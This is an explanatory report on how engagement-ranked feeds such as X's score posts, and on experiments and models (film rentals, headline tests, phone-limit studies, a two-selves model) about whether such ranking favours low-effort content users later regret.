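# Engagement-based recommender systems and the selection of low-effort content

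## How engagement ranking works and where effort comes in

A recommender system is software that selects the few posts, videos, songs or products a person sees from a large stock. Social media feeds and video services depend on these systems because nobody could look through everything people upload. Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or some seconds of watching. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) names Facebook, LinkedIn, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit among the platforms that switched to this method from date order or some other rule. The paper grew out of a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven large platforms, so part of its evidence is insider testimony.

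Critics say that engagement ranking favours low-effort content, which takes little mental work to start, follow and continue. They worry that such content crowds out material of lasting value, meaning material that users still endorse on reflection or that later benefits their learning, mood or relationships. Whether ranking has this effect depends a good deal on how it works.

### From candidates to a ranked feed

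X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of its ranking code, so its For You feed shows the method in unusual detail. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version step by step. When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers whose posts match the user's interests. It drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything more than 48 hours old. A machine-learning model then predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of 15 kinds of engagement. The software combines these predictions into one score:

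score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight, or number of points, that the company gives that action. This weighted sum is the value function. After some adjustments, the posts with the highest scores go to the top. By default, the 2025 code multiplies the score of a stranger's reply by 0.75 twice, which cuts it to 0.5625 of its original value, and later steps mix in advertisements. X also describes a newer version, built on its Grok language model, as a weighted combination of predicted actions. Some of the weights are negative. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists blocks, mutes and reports among the predicted actions, along with likes, replies and dwell time (how long a user lingers on a post).

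Data can prove the predictions wrong, whereas the weights are, as Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the company's judgement of what each action is worth. In 2023 Twitter gave a reply 13.5 points, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. The 2025 release gave all 30 weights a default of zero and left out the real values. In August 2026 X published weights again, with the reply down to 5. Copying a post's link then earned about 20 points, forty times as much as a like, according to Social Media Today. Platforms change these numbers often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes, so any published set shows only the weights in use at the time.

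### An invented example

Suppose a video service predicts only two actions, watching a video and saving it for later, and has to rank a light clip and a demanding explainer. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Predicted watch | Predicted save | Score, save weight 5 | Score, save weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light clip | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Demanding explainer | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

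A watch has a weight of 1 throughout. With a save weight of 5, the clip scores 0.6 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.65 and the explainer scores 0.2 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.60, so the clip ranks first. Doubling the save weight to 10 puts the explainer first. The order changes at a save weight of about 5.7, even though the videos and the viewer stay the same.

A sum also allows one action to make up for the absence of another, which Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, 27 units of predicted likes could replace one unit of predicted replies, however few replies a post was likely to get. Li and Gao propose rules that count quick reactions only if slower ones accompany them. One rule multiplies the points for slow actions by one plus the points for quick actions. If saving is the slow action and watching is the quick one, and the save weight stays at 5, the clip in the example gets 0.05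 × 1.6 = 0.08 and the explainer gets 0.40 × 1.2 = 0.48.

Li and Gao tested their rules in a simulation of Twitter's 2023 ranker, calibrated on about 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to hold back posts from low-credibility sources relative to credible ones, and sometimes had the opposite effect. Rules that required slow reactions narrowed the gap significantly. The users were simulated and the study measured the credibility of sources, so the result is more relevant to the form of the value function than to how hard posts are to read.

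The effort behind an action is also a problematic sign of value. Li and Gao class replies as thoughtful and retweets as quick. But Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, note that people reply because they are angry, click to find out what an item is about, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. They built a statistical model for Twitter that treats value as a hidden variable and anchors it to one strong signal, clicks on "See less often", which they assumed meant the user did not value the tweet. In their model, replies were stronger evidence of value than clicks, but retweets, the quick action in Li and Gao's classification, were stronger evidence than replies.

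### What retraining does to the winner

After the feed shows its top items, the company trains the prediction model on what users did with them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which users' behaviour becomes data, the data shape the algorithm, the algorithm determines what users see, and what they see shapes their next behaviour.

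In the invented service, this can entrench a first result. If the save weight is 5 and the service shows the clip to 1,000 people and the explainer to nobody, it collects about 600 watches and 10 saves for the clip and no data on the explainer. If the predicted save rate for the explainer was too low and 10 per cent of viewers would really have saved it, its score should have been 0.70, above the clip's 0.65. The service gets no data to correct this error because nobody sees the explainer. Video makers may also notice which format attracts viewers and produce more of it, which gives the model still more clips to learn from.

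The loop does not inherently favour easy content. If the save weight had been 10, the loop would have entrenched the explainer. Companies can also weaken the loop by showing some items at random. Milli and colleagues say that recommender systems commonly have data from randomly shown items, because tests of new algorithms often use a randomised baseline.

There is good evidence that exposure can lead to more exposure. In the MusicLab experiment of Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), which Lerman discusses, participants rated unknown songs that the site ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs took most of the attention, different songs became popular in identical settings, and a song's quality, as measured in a control condition, predicted its popularity poorly. The experiment did not test whether easier songs became more popular. Lerman gives a reason to expect that ranking would favour easier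 content. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike across people than considered judgements, so they are easier for a model to predict, and training on behaviour favours them. This is an inference from psychology, made in a position paper without new data.

### What platforms measure, and what they aim at

Engagement is only one of the signals a platform can use. Cunningham and colleagues sort the metrics into six groups.

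| Metric | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action on one item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Retention | Whether a user keeps returning to the service | Daily or monthly active users, sessions |
| Quality score | A rating of the item, the same for every viewer | Informativeness, toxicity, spam |
| Item-level survey | An answer about one item | Was it worth your time? |
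| User-level survey | An answer about the whole service, or about the user's own state or attitudes | Satisfaction, well-being |
| User control | A setting or button that changes future ranking | Block, mute, "see less like this" |

Platforms have the least data on the signals closest to users' considered judgement. They show item-level surveys to a small random sample of users, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between these predictions and real answers, which is weak for any single item but may still help when summed over millions. On most platforms, only a few per cent of users adjust any control other than the follow button. User-level surveys cover the outcomes that matter most, but ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations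 over one to six months. Effects this small are hard to detect even in a large experiment, and these experiments do not capture effects on society as a whole, so a null result is weak evidence that a ranking change is harmless.

A platform can "maximise" one of these metrics in four senses, which arguments about social media often confuse. A company goal is a total that managers watch, such as daily users or revenue. A holdout goal is a team's target over six to twelve months, measured against a random group of users who did not receive the team's new features. A launch test compares users with and without one feature, usually for a week or two, to inform the decision to release it. A ranking weight is a number in the value function. An executive can truthfully say that the company aims for retention while the formula rewards clicks, because the first is a company goal and the second is a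 ranking weight. If a change raises clicks in its first two weeks but drives some people away in the fourth month, it will pass a launch test, and only a comparison with a holdout group will reveal the loss.

Engagement ranking raises retention. Several platforms told the workshop that users in long-running groups with date-ordered feeds spent much less time on the service and returned less often. Bandy and Lazovich (2022), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reported that users in Twitter's date-order group, begun in 2016, saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the normal feed also used quality scores and other terms, and the date-ordered feed usually had its own filters. The workshop participants also thought that effortful or deliberate actions matter more for retention than quick ones, with a long comment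 mattering more than a short one, a repost with text more than one without, and a bookmark or follow more than a passing view. Most of the evidence for this is private.

Even with good data, a company struggles to find the weights that would maximise retention. Experiments can test only a few combinations because each needs many users and a long run. Existing records cover more cases but don't separate the effect of an action from differences between the people who take it. Retention is itself a quickly measured proxy for an outcome that is slow to appear or can't be observed, and it is imperfect because a person can return every day to a service they wish they didn't use.

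### Starting, following and stopping

Starting an item takes effort because it requires a decision and sometimes a search. Following it takes attention, memory and perhaps prior knowledge. Stopping takes effort too, and how much depends as much on the service's design as on the content. If viewers have to click to start each video, they decide each time whether to continue. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes, and endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, where a reader would otherwise have to choose to load more. Both make continuing the default, so viewing time accumulates without a decision, even if the viewer has fallen asleep.

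A second of watch time is therefore weaker evidence of a viewer's choice on an autoplaying feed than on a page of links. In the invented example, the weight on watch time would reward seconds that autoplay produced, while a save still takes a deliberate tap. Autoplay can suit viewers, such as people who put on music while cooking and want the next song to start by itself.

The effort needed to consume content is different from the effort needed to make it, but the two are easy to confuse. An animated film can take years to produce and little effort to watch, while a chatbot can write forty pages of dense legal prose in minutes that are tiring to read. Some platforms' quality scores add to the confusion by marking copied or "unoriginal" posts as low quality, which is a judgment about how the posts were made. Content that is easy to consume also isn't necessarily bad. A clear weather forecast,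 for example, is useful and takes seconds to read.

Much of the research measures divisiveness, which is different from the effort a post takes to follow. An angry thread about tax law may require close reading, while a video of a sleeping cat is easy to follow without being divisive. Brady and Van Bavel (2021) found that each extra moral-emotional word made a Twitter message 12 per cent more likely to be shared. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) covers a newer study of posts that provoke anger on X. None of these results shows how hard the posts were to follow.

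Li and Gao come closer to measuring effort with one figure from real tweets. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 per cent of the engagement for low-credibility sources and 46.4 per cent for high-credibility ones. But the reply share reflects the effort of responding, and a post that is easy to read can draw a long reply.

### Choices as evidence of what people want

Engagement ranking relies on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. This assumption has some merit, because people give up something to make a choice, if only time, and their choices reveal tastes that nobody would think to ask about in a questionnaire. The alternative is stated preference, what people say they want when asked, but it has its own faults. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that asking whether a post makes you angry often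 gave significantly different results from asking whether it would make people angry. They also said that "worth your time" was such a low standard that most answers were at the top of the scale.

Present bias is one reason choices and answers differ. People with this bias give immediate consequences, good or bad, more weight than they would when choosing in advance. Economists often model this by multiplying the value of everything that comes later by a factor β, smaller than one. In an invented example, β is 0.5, the explainer takes 4 units of effort while it plays and brings 6 units of benefit afterwards, and the clip brings 1 unit of pleasure at once. A viewer planning today what to watch tomorrow halves all of these values, so the explainer is worth 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1 and the clip 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Tomorrow the effort is immediate, so the explainer is worth −4 + 0.5 × 6 = −1 and the clip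 1, and the viewer chooses the clip. Demanding content is especially prone to this reversal because the effort comes before the benefit. A later section covers a formal model in which one self scrolls and another looks back on the scrolling.

A platform cannot tell from a click on the clip whether the viewer gave in to an impulse or simply wanted a laugh. More clicks of the same kind will not separate the two, so the evidence has to come from choices viewers make in advance, answers they give afterwards, or what happens to them over the following months. The cases ahead concern when immediate behaviour misleads about value, and which of these other measures does better.

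## Films, headlines and phone time: experiments on what people choose and what they wish for

Psychologists and economists compared people's plans with their later choices long before feeds ranked posts by engagement. Films suited this research because people can choose one days ahead or the same evening they watch it, and because some films take far more effort to watch than others.

### Serious films for later, light films for tonight

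Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, let people choose from real "highbrow" and "lowbrow" films. Some participants chose several films at once, so they would watch most of them only after a delay, while others chose one at a time. The researchers treated highbrow films as virtues, which have a small drawback now and a large reward later, and lowbrow films as vices, which have a small reward now and a large drawback later. In an account of the experiment published by Farrell (2004) in *More on Netflix*, his correspondent Hunt Stilwell gives *Schindler's List* as an example of a virtue and *Armageddon* and *The Mask* as examples of vices.

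People who chose in advance picked more highbrow films, as present bias predicts. In a second experiment, people who chose in advance also picked more lottery tickets for a later prize draw, rather than instant-win tickets. Neither kind of ticket takes concentration, so delay can affect a choice even when mental effort plays no part. The film result alone therefore doesn't show that people were avoiding mental work.

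Choosing several films together also meant both choosing in advance and putting together a set, and people tend to like variety in a set. Read and his co-authors expected participants to mix highbrow and lowbrow films more when they chose several at once, and they did. Someone with no bias towards the present might pick a comedy every night but add one serious film to a batch of three for variety.

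Stilwell raised a different doubt, that "vice" and "virtue" fitted films poorly because the two types hardly differ in their downsides. A light comedy has no after-effect like a hangover, and if the downside is wasted time, a serious film takes up an evening too.

### How long renters kept the serious ones

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern among paying customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Customers kept an online queue of films, and Quickflix posted the next one whenever they returned a disc. On the most popular plan, they paid a flat monthly fee and could keep three discs at home without late fees. They therefore chose their rentals in advance but decided what to watch on the evening itself. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006.

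The researchers scored films using ratings by 145 American volunteers. Each volunteer rated 60 films twice from 1 to 7, once as a "should" film with long-term value and once as a "want" film with short-term value. A film's score was its "should" rating minus its "want" rating. Only 500 of the rated films were in the Quickflix library, so the researchers estimated scores for all 17,258 titles from traits such as genre and age. Those traits explained 44 per cent of the variation in the volunteers' scores, so any single film's score is a rough estimate. The two ratings correlated only weakly, at −0.22, so many films had both kinds of value or neither.

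Customers kept serious films slightly longer. An increase of one standard deviation in the score went with a loan 2 per cent longer, or about six hours on the average loan of 12 days. At the extremes, the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, about a day and a half longer than the science-fiction thriller *Alien vs. Predator*. The researchers also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3 per cent of the time when the more serious film came first in the queue, compared with 11.3 per cent when the lighter film came first. In separate analyses of individual customers, 55 per cent tended to keep serious films longer, though many of these estimates are noisy because each customer had only about 26 rentals.

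A renter might sensibly keep a documentary at home for the rare evening when she is in the mood for it. Milkman and colleagues call this the film's option value. They argue that if the delay were sensible, experienced renters would have no reason to change. But the effect was about 38 per cent smaller for customers whose number of rentals was one standard deviation above average, and these customers did not rent fewer serious films. The researchers concluded that people learn to curb their procrastination. The evidence supports their view to some extent, but experienced renters may instead have learned to predict their moods and time their serious films better, in which case their earlier delays need not have been mistakes. The study also found no statistically significant learning in the reversals of order.

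In a separate survey, 121 people who remembered returning films out of order picked one of three explanations. About 65 per cent said the light film was more appealing at the time, and 31 per cent said they were saving the serious one for the right mood. Many delays may have been deliberate, at least as people remember them.

The study's figures allow a rough check on whether effort or worthiness caused the delay, although the study did not measure mental effort. The table gives the effect of each genre with a film's other recorded traits held constant.

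| Genre | Effect on "should minus want" score | Effect on length of loan |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | +1.9 | +1% (not significant) |
| Drama | +0.5 | +2% |
| Foreign | +0.3 (not significant) | +5% |
| Music | −0.1 (not significant) | +4% |
| Comedy | −0.8 | −1% |
| Science fiction | −0.7 | −2% |

Volunteers gave documentaries by far the highest scores for worthiness, yet renters kept them hardly any longer than other films. Renters kept foreign films longest, although the volunteers did not rate them as clearly more worthy. Many foreign films have subtitles, which viewers have to read throughout, so effort explains this result better than worthiness. Effort does not explain the result for music films, which are not hard to follow. Perhaps people played a concert more than once before returning it.

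### Is the plan mistaken, or the choice?

Nobody asked the Quickflix customers whether they were happy with the film they ended up watching. *Alien vs. Predator* may be the right choice after a ten-hour shift. At eight in the evening a renter knows how tired she is, which she did not know when she filled her queue, and changing her mind because of new information is not a bias. Plans can also be wishful, because adding a documentary to a list takes no effort and lets people think of themselves as viewers of documentaries.

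This objection shows that departing from a plan isn't automatically a failure of self-control, but it doesn't fully explain why the gap always runs in the same direction. People know they are often tired on weekday evenings, so if light films usually suit those evenings, good planners would choose them in advance. A consistent gap means that people misjudge their future moods, weigh effort and pleasure differently when choosing for later than when choosing for now, or keep a wider range of films at home than they expect to watch. The film studies can't distinguish between these explanations. Read and colleagues ended by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want.

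The phone experiment below offers better evidence, because participants could limit their own future choices and then had to live with the limits.

### Simple headlines and reading effort

Serious and light films differ in violence, prestige, subject and length, as well as in how much effort they take to watch. News sites offer a cleaner comparison, because editors often write several headlines for one story and show them to different readers at random. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) analysed 7,371 such tests, with 19,926 headlines, that *The Washington Post* ran between March 2021 and December 2022. They scored each headline's simplicity by how common its words were, how short its words and sentences were, how informal its style was and how few characters it had.

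Within each test, the researchers compared the simplest headline with the most complex one. The larger the difference in simplicity, the more clicks tended to favour the simpler headline, but the correlation was only 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in simplicity accounted for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in click differences. When they repeated the analysis on 22,664 tests from Upworthy, a site known for uplifting stories, they found a correlation of 0.022, or about 0.05 per cent of the variation.

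Shulman and colleagues reply that small effects add up on a large site. They calculate that if 70 million monthly visitors each read three stories, a rise in the click rate from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent brings the simpler stories more than 200,000 extra readers. This illustrates the scale fairly, though the 0.1-point rise is an assumption. A ranking system that retrains on clicks could also compound a small advantage, as the previous section described, but these tests did not include such a loop, since each ended after comparing headlines for a single story.

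In another study of the Upworthy tests, *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and found no significant effect of reading ease. They had predicted that harder headlines would do better, because less readable text may carry more information. Longer headlines did slightly better than shorter ones. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before they had access to most of the data, which prevented them from searching for whichever pattern looked significant.

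The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gligorić and colleagues recorded only which headline in a pair was easier to read, while Shulman and colleagues used the size of the difference and added other signs of simplicity, such as common words. The earlier study's estimate for reading ease was also slightly positive, and its margin of error included both zero and a small benefit. Any advantage of readable headlines on Upworthy was tiny.

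Emotion mattered much more than reading ease. In the analysis by Gligorić and colleagues, the coefficient for negative emotion words was almost ten times as large. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) estimated that each negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent. On this evidence, a feed that ranks headlines by clicks would favour negative wording much more than easy wording.

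Shulman and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with 524 people recruited online. Each participant read ten headlines and picked one to read further. When the headlines under test had simple wording, 69 per cent of participants picked one of them, compared with 44 per cent when the wording was complex. Participants then judged whether various three-word phrases had appeared in the headlines. Those who had read the simple versions did better, which the researchers took as a sign of closer attention. But familiar words may also be easier to remember, so the test may not measure attention alone.

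Professional writers behaved differently. The researchers gave the same task to 249 people who had signed up for a webinar on effective writing, about half of them current or former journalists. Simplicity made no significant difference to what this group picked or remembered, and they remembered more overall than the general readers. When they guessed which of two *Washington Post* headlines had won more clicks, they did no better than chance. People who sign up for a writing webinar are not typical readers, and they may have tried harder on a task related to their work. Still, the result suggests that the appeal of simple text depends on who is reading and why.

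These experiments are the most direct evidence on reading effort, but they concern the effort of starting to read. In the newspaper's tests, every version of a headline led to the same article. A plain headline could bring more people to a long investigation into pension law, and a feed that favoured that headline would then make demanding material easier to start. The experiments measured clicks and memory, but not whether readers finished the articles or thought them worth reading.

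### Whether mental effort feels bad

If thinking is unpleasant in itself, people will lean towards easy content whatever its subject. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) tested whether thinking is unpleasant in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, a meta-analysis that pooled 170 studies with 4,670 participants and 358 tasks, ranging from laboratory puzzles to equipment tests. All the studies used the same questionnaire, in which people rate how much effort a task took and how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt. Effort and bad feeling were strongly correlated across occupations and levels of education, though somewhat less so in Asian studies than in European and North American ones.

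Some laboratory evidence doesn't rely on questionnaires. *Bumpy ride ahead* (2024), a review of this work, reports that people tense the muscle used for frowning when they expect to make a mental effort, and that participants in one experiment were willing to accept physical pain to avoid such effort. The paper cautions that these signs don't establish that people consciously felt bad about the task ahead.

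Effort does not always put people off. *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants rated their effort and discomfort while doing a hard memory task. The two ratings correlated strongly, but changes in them correlated only moderately, at 0.46. Over the session, effort ratings fell while discomfort rose. Discomfort predicted whether people were willing to do the task again, but effort did not. If the same holds for videos, viewers could come back after a demanding video that absorbs them but would not after an easy one that bores them.

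People also seek out effort, doing crosswords, learning the piano and reading long Russian novels without being paid. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* (2023) may help explain why. It found that effort demanded by a task went with negative feelings, while effort people decided to give went with positive ones. The suggested explanation is that control matters, so people dislike effort that is imposed on them but may enjoy effort they choose. The data are correlational, so people may simply give more effort to tasks they already like.

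The distinction matters for feeds because the software, rather than the viewer, chooses the next item. Someone who looks up a lecture has already decided to make the effort of watching it, but someone shown the same lecture between two jokes has not. A low click rate on lectures in a feed could therefore reflect the setting as much as the viewer's appetite for lectures. No study here tested this directly, and researchers or employers had set most of the tasks in the meta-analysis, which is the kind of effort people would be expected to dislike most.

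### Paying people to use their phones less

The strongest evidence that people want to behave differently comes from time spent on phones. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a randomised experiment on smartphone use in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. They tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok.

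Some participants could temporarily earn $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use. They cut nearly an hour a day while the bonus lasted. This alone is weak evidence about self-control, since people will give up many things they enjoy for enough money. Better evidence comes from the three weeks after the payments stopped, when these participants still used the apps about 20 minutes a day less than others did, so using less for a while had weakened the habit.

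A person can be glad of a habit, as when practising the piano makes her enjoy it more. The second part of the experiment therefore gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, starting the next day, with no payment for using it. Someone whose wishes stay the same from one day to the next gains nothing by restricting tomorrow's choices, because tomorrow she can stop when she wants to. People with the tool nevertheless cut their use by a little over 20 minutes a day, or about 16 per cent.

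The economists then fitted a mathematical model of habit and temptation to these results. They estimated that the same people would use the apps 31 per cent less if they had no self-control problems. For somebody who spends 150 minutes a day on the apps, that would be about 46 minutes less. This estimate is larger than the effect of the limits because people only partly recognise their own self-control problems, and so restrict themselves too little. It depends on the model's assumptions about how temptation works, while the two reductions in use were measured in the experiment. The next section presents a formal model of the same conflict between two selves.

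The objection about wishful planning is weaker here than it was for films. A limit set for tomorrow is also a plan, but these participants ran into their limits day after day and could learn whether they disliked them, whereas filling a DVD queue restricts nobody. Participants also reported being less likely to lose sleep over their phones or to use them to procrastinate or escape anxiety, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). These answers are closer to a considered endorsement than anything in the film studies, though they are self-reports by people who knew the experiment was about using phones less.

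The study also ran during the first year of the Covid pandemic, when many people were at home more than usual. In a policy brief also titled *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) attribute about one third of social media use to addiction. The brief uses the same 2020 experiment, so it restates the earlier estimate and does not independently confirm it.

The larger limitation for the question of low-effort content is that the experiment measured minutes, not the kind of content that filled the unwanted time. Participants may have wanted fewer sleepy hours of short clips, but also fewer arguments about politics, fewer news alerts or less time comparing themselves with friends. Still, the results show that a ranking system that treats all viewing time as a success will include a good deal of time that users would rather have spent elsewhere.

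### When people would pay for everyone to leave

People can also use a service they dislike without any lapse of self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put prices on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Real money depended on some of the answers, so the students had a reason to be honest.

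Participants wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram if other students stayed on the service. An economist who relied on revealed preference would take these sums as the apps' value to users. When the researchers asked about other students at the same university leaving too, users were willing to pay an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

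These answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a student matches the averages for TikTok, and a month in which nobody on campus uses it is worth zero to her. A month in which everybody uses it, including her, is then worth −$28, because she would pay that much to avoid it. A month in which everybody but her uses it is worth $59 less than that, or −$87. She stays on TikTok because being the only one off it is the worst of the three, perhaps because she would miss her friends' jokes and plans there. The $59 measures how much worse it is to be left out and does not measure whether the app makes her life better.

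This trap differs from a failure of self-control in what the user regrets. Someone with a self-control problem plans to watch for ten minutes, watches for an hour and wishes she had kept to the plan. A trapped student can follow her plan exactly, because using the app is her best choice both in advance and in the moment, given what everyone else does. A time limit on one's own phone would help someone with a self-control problem but could leave the trapped student worse off. She needs others to cut back with her, through an agreement among friends or a school-wide rule. One person can have both problems, and total screen time is not enough to tell them apart.

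Students' answers in the trap study may also have been wishful. They had to imagine a campus without TikTok, which few of them had experienced as adults, and they may have pictured friends meeting in person when those friends would have moved to another app. Some may have named a price that reflected their disapproval of the company rather than what four weeks without the app was worth to them. College students also depend on a dense local network more than most users do, so the amounts may not apply to a forty-year-old who follows cooking channels.

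A network of people who posted dense essays to each other could trap its members in the same way, so the trap does not require easy content. It does make the measures that a platform might use to correct for impulsive clicks less reliable. Trapped users come back every day, so retention looks healthy. They may even answer truthfully that a video was worth their time, since all their friends were talking about it. To detect the trap, a researcher has to ask about a world in which the other users have left too, and ordinary product tests do not compare that world with the present one.

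## A model of users who watch more than they want

A company that cared only about making its users happy, and not about advertising money, could still build a feed that people regret using, because it has to infer what they want from what they do and may infer wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modeled this error mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills the bowl. The guest eats those too, despite having hoped to stop.

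### Two selves in one viewer

The model splits a viewer into an impulsive self (system 1) and a reflective self (system 2). The viewer watches a feed one item at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the viewer moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the items the impulsive self will go on to watch.

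Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever else the viewer could do in the time one item takes, such as sleeping or phoning a friend. This is her outside option.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. The paper calls it the span of the content.
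- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. This is the content's moreishness.

A session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. After each item in the wanted part, there is a 1 − q chance that the viewer has had enough, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. She gains v from each item and gives up W to watch it, so her average net gain from the wanted part is (v − W)/(1 − q).

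After that, further items are worth nothing to the reflective self, but the viewer can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. She watches one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, and the sum p + p² + p³ + … equals p/(1 − p). Each unwanted item costs her W. Adding the two parts gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

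If the utility would be negative, the viewer stays away and both quantities are zero.

The table takes W = 1 and v = 2, so that a wanted item is worth twice the alternative.

| Moreishness p | Span q | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
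| 0.95 | 0.9 | stays away | stays away | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 18/19 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

If a company makes its feed steadily more moreish, sessions grow from 10 items to 20, and then the user stops visiting, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going "cold turkey". Sessions are always longest when the user's utility reaches zero, because as long as she gains anything from her visits, the company can make the feed slightly more moreish and she will still come.

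Two rows of the table have sessions of 19 items. In one the viewer gains 1 and in the other she gains 19, and a company that records only session length can't tell them apart.

### Chips, salad and the content manifold

A company can't set p, q and v directly. It chooses features it can observe, such as topic, format or length, and each choice produces some combination of the three hidden quantities. The paper calls the set of achievable combinations the content manifold. When a company tests different features, it tries different combinations without knowing what they are, and it observes only the resulting engagement.

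Higher moreishness isn't always bad for the viewer, because it may come with better content. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, while W stays at 1 and q at 0.9. The viewer's utility then climbs from 10 at p = 0 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68, where sessions last about 12 items. Past that point sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at p = 0.95, where sessions last 29.5 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the viewer's utility only up to p = 0.68.

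Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed with the most engagement, if it differs from the feed with the most utility, must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case involves no loss of self-control. Suppose p is zero and W is 1. A learner stays for 5 lessons of a short course with v = 3 and q = 0.8, and gets a utility of 10. She stays for 10 lessons of a padded course with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and gets a utility of 5. She wants every lesson of the padded course, because it takes her that long to learn what she came for.

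They also prove that maximising engagement does viewers little harm if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For a feed whose best version has sessions of 10 items and a utility of about 10, maximising engagement lowers the viewer's utility by at most about 1.1 if moreishness never exceeds 0.05 and every value lies within 0.05 of 2. In a poster on the model, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of calculus tutorials, where the most-viewed one might be the best.

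A company that relies on engagement data will promote moreish items even if it wants to serve its users well. An independent programmer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for the user's benefit would promote the same items, because the user's clicks and viewing time would be the only data available.

The model has no variable for mental effort. A light clip may well be moreish because watching another takes no work, in which case engagement ranking will favour low-effort content. But a demanding crime serial that ends each episode on a cliffhanger is also moreish, and a weather forecast is easy to follow but doesn't make people want another. The model therefore explains how a feed can come to favour viewing that users don't want, but whether that viewing is also low-effort is an empirical question.

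### Surveys, breaks and thumbnails

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out which kind of content a company has. The simplest is to ask a small sample of users how satisfied they were with a session and compare their answers with the session's length. In the example with v = 2 and q = 0.9, each extra item adds 1 to the viewer's utility when p is zero. When p is 0.9, sessions of 5 items and of 50 items have the same average utility, and when p is 10/11, longer sessions are worse. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so the company would use them to decide how far to trust engagement, and would keep ranking with its behavioural data where the two agree.

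A survey could also ask how long people had wanted to stay. If viewers wanted 10 items and watched 19, the nine unwanted items imply a moreishness of 0.9. Reducing unwanted time to zero is a poor goal, though, because a service could meet it by having no viewers. Where better content is also more moreish, viewers are best off with some unwanted viewing.

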